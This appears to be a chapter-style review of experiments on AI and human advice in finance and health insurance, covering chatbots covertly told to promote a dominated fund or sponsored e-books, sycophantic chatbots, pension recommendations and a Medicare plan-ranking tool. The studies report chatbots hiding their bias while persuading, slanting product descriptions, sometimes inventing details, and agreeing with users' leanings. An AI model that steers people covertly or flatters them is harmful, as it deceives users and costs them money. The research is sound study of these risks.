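A chatbot can have much more influence when the software has already given it the user's details and the menu has only two options. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) ran an online experiment of this kind with a dominated investment fund. They ran it in April and May 2026 and kept 3,700 participants, of whom 2,300 played investors.

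Each investor set up a savings plan with six contributions. She received 100 units of experimental money each time (400 units were worth £1) and chose a fixed amount, from 15 to 100 units, to put into an index fund at every contribution. The rest sat in an account that paid no interest. She chose the amount before seeing the fees of two funds that tracked the same invented index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final balance, while the other charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final balance.

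If she invests x units each time, her fund is worth

(x − purchase fee) × (1 − percentage fee) × growth

at the end. Growth depends on the index, so it is the same for both funds. The 9% fund is therefore better whenever 0.91(x − 2) is greater than 0.97(x − 6), which is true when x is below about 66.7.

| Units invested each time | Left after fees in the 9% fund | Left after fees in the 3% fund | Dominated fund |
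|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25.48 | 23.28 | 3% fund |
| 66 | 58.24 | 58.20 | 3% fund |
| 100 | 89.18 | 91.18 | 9% fund |

Every investor faced one dominated fund, and a number she had already chosen determined which fund that was. Greubel and colleagues could therefore mark each choice as right or wrong.

Of the 300 investors who got no advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. Another 1,200 talked to a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini, a small model. Its system prompt included the investor's amount, both sets of fees, and an instruction to promote one of the two funds, chosen at random, without revealing that it was favouring one. The chatbot had to keep each answer to three short sentences and avoid calculations unless the investor asked for them. The model could give good advice, since it picked the better fund 99% of the time when Greubel and colleagues tested it with a neutral prompt on 1,000 random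 amounts.

Other investors got advice from a person. In 600 cases the adviser was another member of the public, and in 200 it was someone who reported working as a financial adviser. All of these advisers also had a randomly drawn fund to promote, and earned £2.50 if the investor chose it. The table shows how many investors chose the better fund.

| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the dominated fund |
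|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral description | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot provided by the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Member of the public | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Compared with no advice, the neutrally described chatbot raised the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the dominated one. These effects are very large given that most investors sent only one message.

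The money at stake was tiny, though. The index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and otherwise fell by 10%. With those odds, picking the dominated fund cost an investor less than 9 pence on average, however much she invested. Someone who stood to lose $405 a year on a health plan might check the chatbot's arithmetic or ask a friend. But people who hold several credit cards don't repay them more sensibly when more money is at stake, so higher stakes may not protect people as much as we would hope.

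The comparison with no advice also has a weakness, because Greubel and colleagues ran the groups one after another on different weekdays instead of assigning people to them at random. The groups differed in some ways; for example, 38% of the unadvised investors came from Africa, compared with 16% of those advised by members of the public. Adjusting for the measured differences changed the two effects only slightly, to 21.6 and 30.2 points. The direction of the advice was random within each group, so the gap of more than 50 points between the two columns for each chatbot is very reliable.

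### Investors who would have chosen well on their own

The 63.7% average combines two groups with very different results. Without advice, 87.7% of investors who put in 67 units or more chose the 3% fund, which was better for them. Among those who put in less, only 28.1% chose correctly, much worse than chance. Greubel and colleagues suggest that many people simply picked the lower percentage fee, which looks like the annual charge on a real fund. That rule leads to the better fund only for the larger investments.

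Good advice helped the small investors a lot. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, 74% of them chose it with the neutral description and 86% with the bank's. Bad advice did most of its harm among the large investors. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, fewer than half of them chose the better one, down from 87.7%. When a human adviser from the general public promoted the worse fund, the share fell only to 70.5%.

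The large investors were somewhat more financially literate on average, but some had probably chosen well only because the familiar rule suited them. They would have had no good answer to a chatbot that gave them a reason to abandon that rule. It is therefore risky for an evaluator to leave people who already choose well out of a trial, because they have the most to lose from a bad adviser, just as people who start in plan A can only lose from adviser Y in the first section.

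### A disclosed interest that made no difference

Investors in the bank group learned that another participant was playing the role of their bank and would receive a bonus that depended on which fund the investors chose. Greubel and colleagues had expected this to make the investors more sceptical. It made no detectable difference, but the margin of error was wide enough that an effect of eight or nine points could have gone undetected when the chatbot promoted the dominated fund.

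The disclosure was weak because it didn't give the size of the bonus (£2.50) or, more importantly, say which fund would earn it. An investor who wanted to discount the advice couldn't tell whether the bank's interest matched or conflicted with hers. A notice saying "we earn £2.50 if you choose this fund" might work better, though the experiment doesn't show whether it would. But many real disclosures are about as vague as this one.

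### Why the chatbots beat the human advisers

The bank's chatbot was more persuasive than members of the public by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and by 13.6 points when promoting the dominated one. Greubel and colleagues also compared professional advisers with both chatbots together and found smaller gaps: 6.4 points for the better fund, which is only marginally significant, and 3.6 points for the dominated fund, which could easily be chance. The professional group had only 200 investors, so the safest conclusion is that a cheap chatbot was at least about as persuasive as a professional typing into a chat window. Professionals who meet their clients and know them for years may do better.

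Greubel and colleagues then examined the transcripts to find the source of the chatbots' advantage. Investors sent about as many messages to people as to chatbots, so longer conversations weren't the reason. The chatbots argued from the funds' fees more often (in 91% of conversations, against 81% for people), while human advisers more often brought up other matters, such as past performance or convenience. However, accounting for the types of argument left the chatbots' advantage almost unchanged at nearly 10 points. Differences in tone, readability and length didn't explain it either.

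Persuasiveness did seem to explain much of the gap between chatbots and people in how often investors chose the promoted fund. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini read each transcript, without being told who the adviser was, and rate the advice from 1 to 9 for persuasiveness. Chatbots averaged 6.2 and people 4.7. Each extra point on this scale was associated with a 6.6-percentage-point higher chance that the investor chose the promoted fund. In the conversations for which all the language measures were available, adding this score to the analysis shrank the gap from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2. Adding tone and the other language measures as well brought it back up to 6.3.

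Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from a different company, gave much the same result when Greubel and colleagues had it rate the transcripts, so the score doesn't just reflect a bias in GPT-5 mini towards its own prose. But saying that the chatbot persuaded more people because its advice was more persuasive doesn't explain what made the advice persuasive. Investors also knew whether they were talking to software or a person, and some may have trusted the software more before reading any of its advice. To separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the label, researchers would have to show people identical advice under different labels, as Kapadia and colleagues did in the study of writing styles.

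### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment closer to ordinary shopping than a choice between two funds with a few pence at stake. In it, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, expecting to receive it afterwards. The experimenters secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. Others talked to a shopping chatbot built on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

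| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias and correctly named the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

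The last column is an average score. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and the others scored the share of the books they named that were sponsored.

Nearly all of the increase from 22.4% with the search page to 61.2% with the persuasive chatbot came from telling the model to persuade. Those two conditions differ in both the interface and the use of active persuasion, but the second row isolates the change of interface. A chatbot that only listed sponsored books first had little more effect than the search page, and the difference could be due to chance.

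Labels didn't help much here either. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be chance, though the data also fit a real reduction of up to about 12 points. These labels were much clearer than the bank's disclosure in the fund experiment, since they marked the exact books the chatbot was promoting. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but didn't connect it with what the chatbot told them about the other books.

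Much of the persuasion took place in how the models described the books. They almost always praised sponsored books more warmly, and they added caveats to the unsponsored ones or described them in a flat sentence or two. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of these caveats. The experimenters didn't control which tactics the models used in each conversation, so this is only a correlation. The models rarely made things up, though they did so about three percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others. Most of this advice would have passed a fact-check, as would the slanted summaries in the JANUS tests.

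The experiment can't show harm, because the sponsored books were a random fifth of the catalogue and so were no worse on average than the rest. Salvi and colleagues offered each participant $1 in place of the book, and between 30% and 39% in every group kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups. They take this as a sign that the chatbots had created real enthusiasm, but we would also expect it if people had swapped one decent novel for another. After the experimenters revealed which books were sponsored, about 5% of participants in each persuasion group changed their minds and took the dollar, compared with about 1% in the search group.

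By contrast, someone steered towards a dominated health plan loses money however enthusiastic she feels about it. The fund experiment provides the missing evidence that the same kind of instruction can sell a plainly worse option.

### Chatbots that tend to agree with the user

In both of those experiments, the chatbot had instructions about what to sell. Most people who ask ChatGPT about a pension use a model with no such instructions. The usual worry there is sycophancy. If a user says she is leaning towards plan B, the chatbot may find reasons to support her choice.

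Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested how much AI sycophancy harms people's decisions. They recruited 1,510 American adults in March 2026 and gave each ten tasks from a set of 30. Some tasks had a correct answer, such as estimating a taxpayer's total bill from two tax schedules. Others depended on taste, such as how to split money between a savings account and a share fund. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked for up to four minutes with a chatbot built on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

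The ordinary version of the chatbot was clearly sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's existing leaning. The researchers told a second version to help people feel confident in their leaning, and the share rose to 77%. They also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found the ordinary version fairly typical, if anything slightly more sycophantic than most.

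To see whether the chatbots pushed people further in the direction they already leaned, Conlon and Schwardmann compared the average choices of two groups that had leaned in opposite directions. Without a chatbot, the groups ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. With the ordinary chatbot, the gap was about 0.81, so the conversations brought people closer together. With the more sycophantic version, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to drive people further apart.

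A smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement. Someone who rightly leans towards plan A gains nothing from being talked halfway to plan B. Tasks with correct answers therefore provide more useful evidence. On those tasks, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations, a modest gain. If errors followed a bell curve, this would move someone from the middle of the group to ahead of about 55% of people who had no chatbot. Only seven of the 30 tasks had correct answers, and one of those required people to recall a figure they had seen earlier, which a chatbot could hardly know.

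Still, the result makes sense. A chatbot that gives a user three reasons for plan B and two for plan A may be giving her two reasons for plan A that she hadn't thought of. Agreeing with her that plan B is better does limited harm as long as the chatbot also mentions that plan A costs at least $250 less whatever happens, but it does a lot of harm if the chatbot leaves this out to match her view.

People also became more certain that they had chosen well, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 in matters of taste. Conlon and Schwardmann treat the second figure as a sign that the chatbot improved those decisions too. I would put little weight on it, since certainty rose by nearly the same amount whether or not the task had a correct answer. In the simulated insurance marketplace, people's confidence was almost unrelated to whether they had found the cheapest plan.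 In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more than the ordinary one but reduced errors less, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant. An evaluator who judged the two chatbots by users' confidence would therefore choose the one that reduced errors less.

Users rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, from an average of about 65%. The second difference is only marginally significant. Both are so small that they would hardly discourage a company from making its chatbot more agreeable, but they do count against the idea that customers are demanding a more agreeable chatbot.

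### How much of a recommendation people carry out

Savers can follow part of the advice they get about a whole portfolio, which they can't do when choosing between two funds. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how closely 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions followed such advice. (This is not the Choi of the earlier studies of index funds and matching money.) Each employee divided a hypothetical balance among eleven pension products, saw a portfolio recommended by an AI system and could then revise the first choice. Each received a bonus of up to 30,000 won, or a little over $20, based on simulated returns for the final portfolio.

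Participants were randomly assigned to see one of two fixed recommendations, each from an OpenAI model that was current when the experiment took place in spring 2024. Given the same instructions and product table, GPT-4 Turbo recommended putting 60% of the money into high-risk products, while GPT-4o recommended 20%. GPT-4o's own answers also varied. When Choi and colleagues asked it the same question 100 times, its most common portfolio came up only 16 times.

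To measure uptake across all eleven products at once, they placed each portfolio p on a line between the conservative recommendation C and the aggressive one A:

position = (A − C)·(p − C) / ‖A − C‖²

Each letter stands for a list of eleven percentages. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results, and ‖A − C‖² is A − C multiplied by itself in the same way. A portfolio identical to C scores 0 and one identical to A scores 1. The two groups would have ended up 1 apart if everyone had copied the recommendation they saw, and 0 apart on average if everyone had ignored it.

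The actual difference was 0.37, with a margin of error from 0.30 to 0.43. People who saw the aggressive recommendation finished with about 14 percentage points more of their money in high-risk products than people who saw the conservative one. The recommendations themselves differed by 40 points. Four in five participants changed their portfolios, and almost all of them moved towards the recommendation, typically about halfway. A short explanation of the recommendation made no reliable difference.

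So the advice changed how much risk people took. To judge whether it changed how well they were paid for that risk, Choi and colleagues used the Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = (expected return − return on a safe investment) / standard deviation of the return

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. If a safe account pays 1%, a portfolio with an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. So does one with an expected return of 11% and a standard deviation of 20%. The second has a higher expected return, but its returns vary more, and neither portfolio is better for everyone.

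The two groups' final portfolios had no detectable difference in Sharpe ratio. The experiment had no group that revised its portfolio without advice, so it can't show whether either recommendation was better than none. The two recommended portfolios also had similar Sharpe ratios, about 0.07 apart. That gap assumes the products' returns are unrelated. If the returns moved together even modestly, the ranking of the two recommendations would reverse.

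The study shows that a saver's exposure to risk depended on which model produced the advice, and participants didn't know which model that was. For someone close to retirement, this difference in risk could matter much more than a small change in the Sharpe ratio.

Participants were also poor judges of the recommendation. Afterwards, 27% said that their original portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the one the AI recommended, but this was true for only 3%. The people who were wrong about this had moved less towards the recommendation. They may have ignored it because they overrated their own portfolios, or they may have ignored it first and then exaggerated how good their own portfolios were.

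### When high uptake is bad news

The effect of chatbots on people varied widely across these experiments, and differences between the tasks account for much of the variation. Medical chatbots did not detectably improve their users' choice of action, ordinary chatbots slightly improved people's answers, and chatbots promoting a product changed a large share of choices. In the fund experiment, the chatbot already had all the information it needed and argued for a single conclusion, so an investor could follow it without explaining anything or comparing several suggestions. The medical users had to do both. Choosing a health plan with a general chatbot is closer to the medical task, while using an insurer's own chatbot, which already has the customer's records, is closer to the fund experiment.

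The chatbots in the fund experiment were equally willing to move people in either direction, so their influence was valuable or harmful depending on the instruction they had received. We can work out how often such an adviser has to be right to do more good than harm. If a neutrally described chatbot promotes the better fund for a share q of investors and the dominated one for the rest, the percentage who choose well is

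87.2q + 34.4(1 − q)

Advice raises the share of people who choose well above the 63.7% who did so without it only when q, the probability that the advice is right, is above about 0.55. An adviser that picked its recommendation by tossing a coin would lower the share to 60.8%. Members of the public were less persuasive, so they could be wrong more often before their advice left people worse off, with a break-even q of about 0.48.

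A company that compared advisers by uptake would prefer the chatbot to members of the public. When the fund to promote was chosen at random, about 76% of investors followed the chatbot's advice, while 66% followed advice from a member of the public. Yet slightly more of the people advised by the public ended up in the better fund (64.5%, compared with 60.8% of those advised by the chatbot).

Uptake was somewhat related to quality. Investors followed the chatbot 87% of the time when it promoted the better fund and 66% of the time when it promoted the dominated one. They also rated the better advice slightly higher, at 4.08 out of 5 compared with 3.75. An evaluator comparing the two versions could therefore guess which was which. But a company normally has only one adviser and one uptake figure. If 66% of customers follow its recommendations, the adviser could be a persuasive one promoting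 dominated funds or a less persuasive one promoting good funds.

People can also accept more or less advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser that either commented on every decision or stayed silent on some, chosen at random. The advice was equally good in both versions, and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice when the adviser was sometimes silent, while those who didn't tended to accept less. When the adviser always commented, the self-described experts also accepted less of its advice over time, although the advice remained sound. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of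 repeatedly weighing the AI's view against one's own.

The fund experiment did not test a chatbot that simply tries to find the better fund, which is the case that matters most to an ordinary customer. GPT-5 mini could identify the better fund 99% of the time when asked neutrally. If investors responded to honest advice as they did to the chatbot that happened to promote the better fund, about 87% would choose it, compared with 64% on their own. That is probably the best case for AI advice on a menu with a dominated option, and testing it would take only one more group of investors.

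## Advisers in use

The experiments with chatbots lasted a few minutes and put little money at stake. The most detailed records of advice to real customers on large decisions come from human advisers, some working alone and some with software. These records help in judging AI because someone who doesn't ask a chatbot may ask a broker instead, so an AI adviser that makes mistakes can still be an improvement on the broker.

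### Human advisers and their fees

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, tested financial advisers much as researchers test language models, by inventing clients and recording the advice given to them. Schoar (2015) summarised the audit for a policy forum. Mystery shoppers made more than 250 visits to advisers in and around Boston and asked how to invest their retirement savings. Some posed as clients who wanted to chase past returns or held their savings in their employer's shares. Others posed as clients who already had a textbook portfolio of cheap, well-diversified index funds.

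The advisers encouraged index funds in only 7.5% of the sessions. In half of the sessions, they strongly pushed actively managed funds, which charge more because a manager picks the investments. They often encouraged clients to chase past returns, which made expensive funds easier to sell, and they pushed actively managed funds even on clients who already had the textbook portfolio.

An actively managed fund can beat the index, so it isn't a dominated option, and the audit can't show that every client would have lost money. The clients with good portfolios are still the most useful part of the design because they had the most to lose from bad advice, like people who start in plan A.

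*Brokers versus Retail Investors* (Egan, 2019) examines the market for convertible bonds, which can be converted into company shares. Ordinary investors could buy cheap and expensive versions of otherwise identical bonds at the same time, so the expensive version was dominated. Investors often bought it anyway, and brokers typically earned about twice as much for selling it. In an earlier version, *Brokers vs. Retail Investors* (Egan, 2014), the difference in fees was 1.12 percentage points, or $112 on a $10,000 purchase. Investors bought more of the expensive bonds than of the cheap ones, which is hard to explain if they were simply looking for the best price. Egan considers the brokers' fees partly responsible. Unlike the chatbots that promoted a dominated fund only when instructed to, these brokers had a financial incentive to sell the dominated option.

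Schoar reports that advisers with a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the client's interest, gave better and less biased advice than those registered only as brokers. Advisers were not assigned this duty at random, so some of the difference may come from the kind of person who takes each job. Schoar also says that a German rule requiring advisers to explain how they are paid had no noticeable effect, which fits the weak effects of disclosure in the chatbot experiments.

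### Medicare agents without a sales motive

If fees were the only problem, advisers with no reason to favour one product should give good advice. Gruber and colleagues studied about 800 such advisers at one of the largest private Medicare exchanges in the United States, where retirees from big companies choose their plans. Customers could enrol only through an adviser. The exchange paid advisers by the hour, plus a bonus per enrolment, which was the same for every plan of a given type.

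In 2015, 31,090 of the exchange's customers chose a Medicare Advantage plan with drug coverage, from an average of about 12 options. Fewer than one in ten chose the plan with the lowest expected cost. On average, customers missed out on savings of $1,261 a year, or about 30% of their total costs.

Customers working with agents made the same mistakes that people make alone. They gave a dollar of premium 6.5 times the weight of a dollar of expected medical bills, close to what Abaluck and Gruber found among people choosing drug plans. They also disliked deductibles for their own sake. The estimates imply that a customer would pay about $353 in extra premium to avoid $100 of deductible, even if the deductible added nothing to her expected bills.

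Part of the $1,261 may have bought things customers wanted, such as a broad choice of doctors. But a reasonable preference for more choice wouldn't make anyone weigh a dollar of premiums as heavily as several dollars of medical bills. Removing the sales motive evidently wasn't enough to produce good advice.

### How the prediction tool worked

By 2017 the exchange had built a tool from the company Picwell into its agents' software. Agents entered the customer's age, sex, location and regular prescriptions, and the tool estimated costs and ranked plans on the agent's screen. Customers spoke only with the agent.

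The software used a machine-learning model to find people like the customer in the records of about 1.2 million Medicare Advantage members. It then calculated what those people's medical care and drugs would have cost them under each plan available to the customer. A plan's expected cost was the average of these amounts plus the premium, and their spread showed how risky the plan was.

Finally, the software combined cost and risk into a score out of 100. It marked plans green if they scored 90 or more, yellow from 75 to 89, and red below 75. It measured risk with the satisfaction function described earlier, and set r at 0.0004 for everyone because the exchange couldn't ask customers how they felt about risk. Someone with that r would pay about $550 to avoid a coin toss between losing $1,000 and losing nothing.

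On the earlier menu of plans A, B and C, the tool would rank A first for every buyer, including one who doesn't mind risk and would be $100 a year better off with C. It would always rank B last. Gruber and colleagues measured foregone savings by expected cost alone, so they would count a buyer who took the tool's advice and chose A as giving up $100. Their measure would therefore have stayed above zero even if every buyer had followed the tool.

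### What changed by 2017

In 2017 the average foregone savings of 27,739 customers were $895, about $365 less than in 2015. Some of that drop could have come from changes in the plans on sale. To allow for this, Gruber and colleagues estimated how much weight choices gave to premiums, expected bills, risk, networks and brands in each year. They then applied both sets of weights to the 2017 menus:

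gain = loss with 2015 weights − loss with 2017 weights = $1,173 − $895 = $278

By this estimate, the tool removed about a quarter of the loss. The share of customers in the plan with the lowest expected cost rose from 9.8% to 18.0%, and the share in a plan within $500 of that cost rose from 24.2% to 47.4%. Customers using the tool gave about equal weight to a dollar of premium and a dollar of expected bills. The extra premium they would pay to avoid $100 of deductible fell from about $353 to $68, though it should have been zero.

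Average call time also fell 21%, from 53 minutes to 42. Calls are the exchange's main cost of enrolling a customer, so it would have had a reason to adopt the tool even if the tool had not improved customers' choices.

The gains were largest among the agents whose customers had done worst before.

| Agents, ranked by their 2015 results | Customers' average foregone savings in 2015 | Estimated yearly gain per customer by 2017 |
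|---|---|---|
| Best fifth | $893 | −$55 |
| Second fifth | $1,086 | $118 |
| Middle fifth | $1,213 | $133 |
| Fourth fifth | $1,369 | $305 |
| Weakest fifth | $1,734 | $354 |

The exchange assigned customers to agents at random, so the 2015 differences between agents can't come from some of them getting harder cases. The weaker agents had about as much experience as the others and spent about as long on the phone, but they gave far too much weight to premiums. The weakest fifth of agents weighted premiums 16 times as heavily as expected bills, while the best fifth weighted them about twice as heavily. In 2017 the ratio was close to one in every group.

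The dollar gains in the table probably exaggerate the contrast between the weakest and best agents. Some agents in the weakest fifth had had an unlucky year and would have improved without any tool, while some in the best fifth had been lucky. Gruber and colleagues reply that luck would have made the best agents worse by as much as it made the weakest better. That would be true only if the tool had no average effect. If the average gain was $150 and some of the agents' good and bad luck didn't repeat, the top and bottom rows would look much the same as they do. More convincingly, they found the same pattern among agents with more than 50 customers in each year, whose averages depend less on luck.

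The five gains also average about $171, well below $278. An agent needed a 2015 record to get a ranking, and more than half of the agents working in 2017 were not there in 2015. The tool may have helped newcomers more, but the table can't show that.

### Doctor networks and other things the tool left out

The tool's score didn't account for provider networks, so agents who relied on it alone could have moved people to cheap plans that didn't include their doctors. Calls were also 11 minutes shorter, which left agents less time to ask about doctors.

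Gruber and colleagues found that choices continued to favour plans with broader networks. They measured breadth as the percentage of the doctors a customer asked about who were in the plan's network. Going by the published weights, customers valued an extra percentage point as much as a reduction in premiums of about $20 a year in 2015 and $48 in 2017, or a reduction in expected medical bills of about $127 in 2015 and $42 in 2017. The two trends differ because people had been giving bills too little weight.

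This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the network measure describes each plan across a whole state, not whether it included a particular customer's doctors. Agents could have kept the same average preference for broad networks and still moved some customers to plans without doctors they wanted to keep. According to the 2021 version of the study, agents in both years could use a separate tool to look up whether a doctor was in a plan's network.

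Agents overruled the software more clearly with Kaiser Permanente. Kaiser runs its own system of doctors and hospitals, so its plans differ from others in more than price, and they often scored badly. Customers still chose them in 2017, but among people who stood to lose more than $1,000 a year by doing so, the share choosing Kaiser fell from 61% in 2015 to 25% in 2017. Agents seem to have treated the estimated loss as one consideration among several. By contrast, some other well-known brands sold plans much like those of regional insurers, and the large extra amounts that people had effectively paid for those brands mostly disappeared.

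### How well the design supports the result

Random assignment makes comparisons between agents fair, but it doesn't help much with the comparison between years, because every agent had the software by 2017. The $278 estimate depends on the assumption that, without the software, people in 2017 would have weighed costs and brands as they did in 2015. Giving the software to a randomly chosen half of the agents first would have tested that assumption.

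The exchange also trained its agents to use the tool and explain its estimates, so the $278 reflects both the software and the training. Some of the other changes should have worked against the result, such as the fall in agents' average experience from four years to three. Gruber and colleagues had to leave out 2016 because the exchange had too few enrolments that year, so they couldn't check whether choices were already improving before the tool was in general use.

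The 2021 version reports the same $1,260 loss and $278 gain, and adds a national comparison. Gruber and colleagues used enrolment totals for about 16 million Medicare Advantage members in 2015 and 18 million in 2017, mostly in the counties the exchange served. People on the exchange moved towards plans that pay a larger share of medical bills, but people nationally did not. A general change in taste is therefore unlikely to explain the exchange's results.

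The national totals can't show whether members moved to plans that were cheaper for them, because they don't include each person's health. National buyers were also an imperfect guide to what the exchange's customers would have done without the tool, because the weight people gave to premiums rose by about 65% nationally but only 8% on the exchange.

A more serious problem is that Picwell's cost estimates were used both to produce the advice and to help evaluate it, so an error in them could be counted as a saving. The trials of letters and calculators had the same weakness, but predicting a person's medical bills is much harder than pricing a known list of drugs.

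The version of the model in use explained 6.9% of the variation in members' medical spending, excluding drugs. Medicare's own formula explained 1.9% for new members and 12.5% for existing ones, whose diagnoses it can use. A low figure doesn't necessarily mean bad advice, because much of medical spending in a given year is luck, and an adviser can rank plans correctly without knowing who will break a leg. But the model used only age, sex and prescriptions, so it would give the same estimate to two 70-year-old women on the same drugs even if one had a hip replacement scheduled.

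Gruber and colleagues argue that if the estimates were badly wrong, choices would still have seemed to give premiums too much weight in 2017. That doesn't follow, because agents in 2017 were looking at those estimates, so their recommendations would have lined up with the software whether or not it was right. Gruber and colleagues concede part of this point in the 2021 version, where they describe the agents' convergence as in some ways mechanical.

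A simulation in both versions is more reassuring. It took simulated agents who weighed premiums and bills correctly and added random errors to their estimates of each customer's bills. Even with errors of around $3,000, the agents appeared to give premiums less than twice as much weight as bills. In the real 2015 data, premiums got 6.5 times as much weight, so random errors can't explain most of the bias. A systematic error, such as underestimating bills under one type of plan, could still explain it.

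All four authors owned stakes in Picwell, which supplied the data, and one of them worked there. They disclosed this and published unflattering findings about the product. But they stood to gain if the tool looked good, and they made many decisions about what to measure and compare. The result would be much stronger if an outside team repeated the analysis using what customers later paid. Counting the customers in dominated plans each year would also help, since a dominated plan is worse whatever the software predicts.

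### Whether customers later switched plans

Gruber and colleagues looked at whether customers left their plan the following year, as a check that didn't depend on predicted costs. Of those who took the plan with the top score in 2017, 3.2% switched for 2018, compared with 6.8% for plans marked yellow and 8.4% for plans marked red.

People who turned down the recommended plan may have been harder to please in general. To account for this, the team used the random assignment of customers to agents. Some agents' customers ended up in higher-scoring plans than others', and customers assigned to those agents should have been no harder to please than anyone else. They switched less, and a three-point increase in an agent's average score supposedly reduced switching by 7 percentage points.

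That figure is almost certainly too large, because the whole gap between the top-scoring plans and the red ones was only 5.2 points. The published coefficients look like those of a probit, a model that uses a bell curve to convert a score into a probability. If so, the true reduction is about 0.7 percentage points. That would still be a useful result, since so few people switch, but only a tenth of the reduction reported in both versions of the study.

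Agents who follow the software might also be better at their jobs in other ways. Gruber and colleagues checked this with agents who worked in both 2015 and 2017. In 2017, each extra point in an agent's average score was associated with about $69 less in foregone savings per customer. In 2015, customers of the agents who later scored higher had done no better than other customers, so following the tool seems to have mattered more than general ability.

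Switching is also an imperfect test of the software, because the software's scores could have caused some of it. Customers could change plans on the exchange only through an agent. If agents were still using the software the next autumn, they would have told callers in red plans that their plans scored badly and callers in green plans that theirs scored well.

Inertia, which kept many people in bad plans in the earlier studies, is another reason for caution. The 2021 version argues that the real difference in satisfaction is larger than the difference in switching, because inertia keeps some unhappy customers from leaving. It also finds nearly the same effect among 65-year-olds, who were choosing a Medicare plan for the first time. But neither point accounts for people who are content in a bad plan because they don't know what they are losing.

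Switching is better at revealing problems that customers can notice, such as a missing doctor or a rejected claim, than ones they can't. If the tool had moved many people away from doctors they wanted to keep, customers in high-scoring plans should have left more often, but they left less often. This supports the finding on networks more than the $278 figure.

### When better choices raise prices

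An adviser can help each person who uses it and still leave a group of customers no better off, because insurance premiums depend on who buys each plan. Handel (2013) showed in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* how this can happen when inertia has been keeping healthy people in generous plans.

Suppose half of an employer's workers are healthy, with medical bills averaging $2,000 a year, and half are sick, with bills averaging $8,000. A generous plan pays all bills and a basic plan pays half. Each plan's premiums just cover what it pays out. At first, nearly everyone stays in the generous plan out of inertia and pays a premium of $5,000, while a few healthy people pay $1,000 for the basic plan.

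An adviser then correctly tells the other healthy workers that they would save money in the basic plan. Once they leave, the generous plan covers only sick workers and its premium rises to $8,000. The sick workers may then follow, which would raise the basic plan's premium to $2,500.

| Stage | Average yearly cost, healthy worker | Average yearly cost, sick worker | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
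| Nearly all in the generous plan | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Healthy workers move to the basic plan | $2,000 | $8,000 | $5,000 |
| Sick workers follow | $3,500 | $6,500 | $5,000 |

The average cost never changes. The healthy workers' savings come from the sick workers, and everyone ends up without full protection against large bills. Yet an evaluator who held premiums at their original level would credit the adviser with saving each healthy worker $3,000, or an average of $1,500 per worker.

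Handel estimated that reducing inertia at a large employer would improve employees' individual choices but lower overall welfare, because healthy and sick employees would sort more sharply into different health plans. This would roughly double the welfare loss from adverse selection.

This doesn't mean that advisers should leave people in bad plans. In practice, employers and governments can soften the effect by subsidising generous plans or by paying insurers more for sicker members. The size of the harm depends on how premiums respond and how much people value protection, so it could be far smaller elsewhere. Someone who thinks the healthy workers had been overpaying could also see part of their gain as fair.

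Gruber and colleagues found signs of the same sorting on the Medicare exchange. In 2015 customers with high and low expected medical costs chose plans with similar premiums. By 2017 those with higher expected costs tended to choose plans with higher premiums. The healthiest tenth had been more likely than others to choose an expensive plan, but became much less likely to do so. The link between health and the share of bills that a plan pays also strengthened, but remained fairly weak.

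These comparisons rank customers by expected costs, which the tool also used to recommend plans. If agents took the advice, some closer sorting by expected costs was bound to follow. The effect on premiums depends on whether customers' actual bills also became more closely related to their plans. Because the model explained only 6.9% of the variation in medical spending, sorting by actual bills could have increased much less.

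The team didn't estimate the harm from the sorting, which was probably slight in this case. Medicare pays insurers more for members in worse health, which reduces the pressure on premiums. The exchange's customers also made up only about 0.2% of Medicare Advantage members in the counties it served, too few to affect what insurers charged everyone else.

The $278 gain is an estimate for a tool that few people in the market used. If most brokers or chatbots gave similar advice, premiums could change and the saving might shrink. Insurers might also design plans to score well, for instance by shrinking the doctor network, which the tool ignored, and using the money saved to lower the premium. Agents could protect some customers from such a plan by asking about their doctors, but customers who relied on the score alone would see only that the plan had become cheaper.

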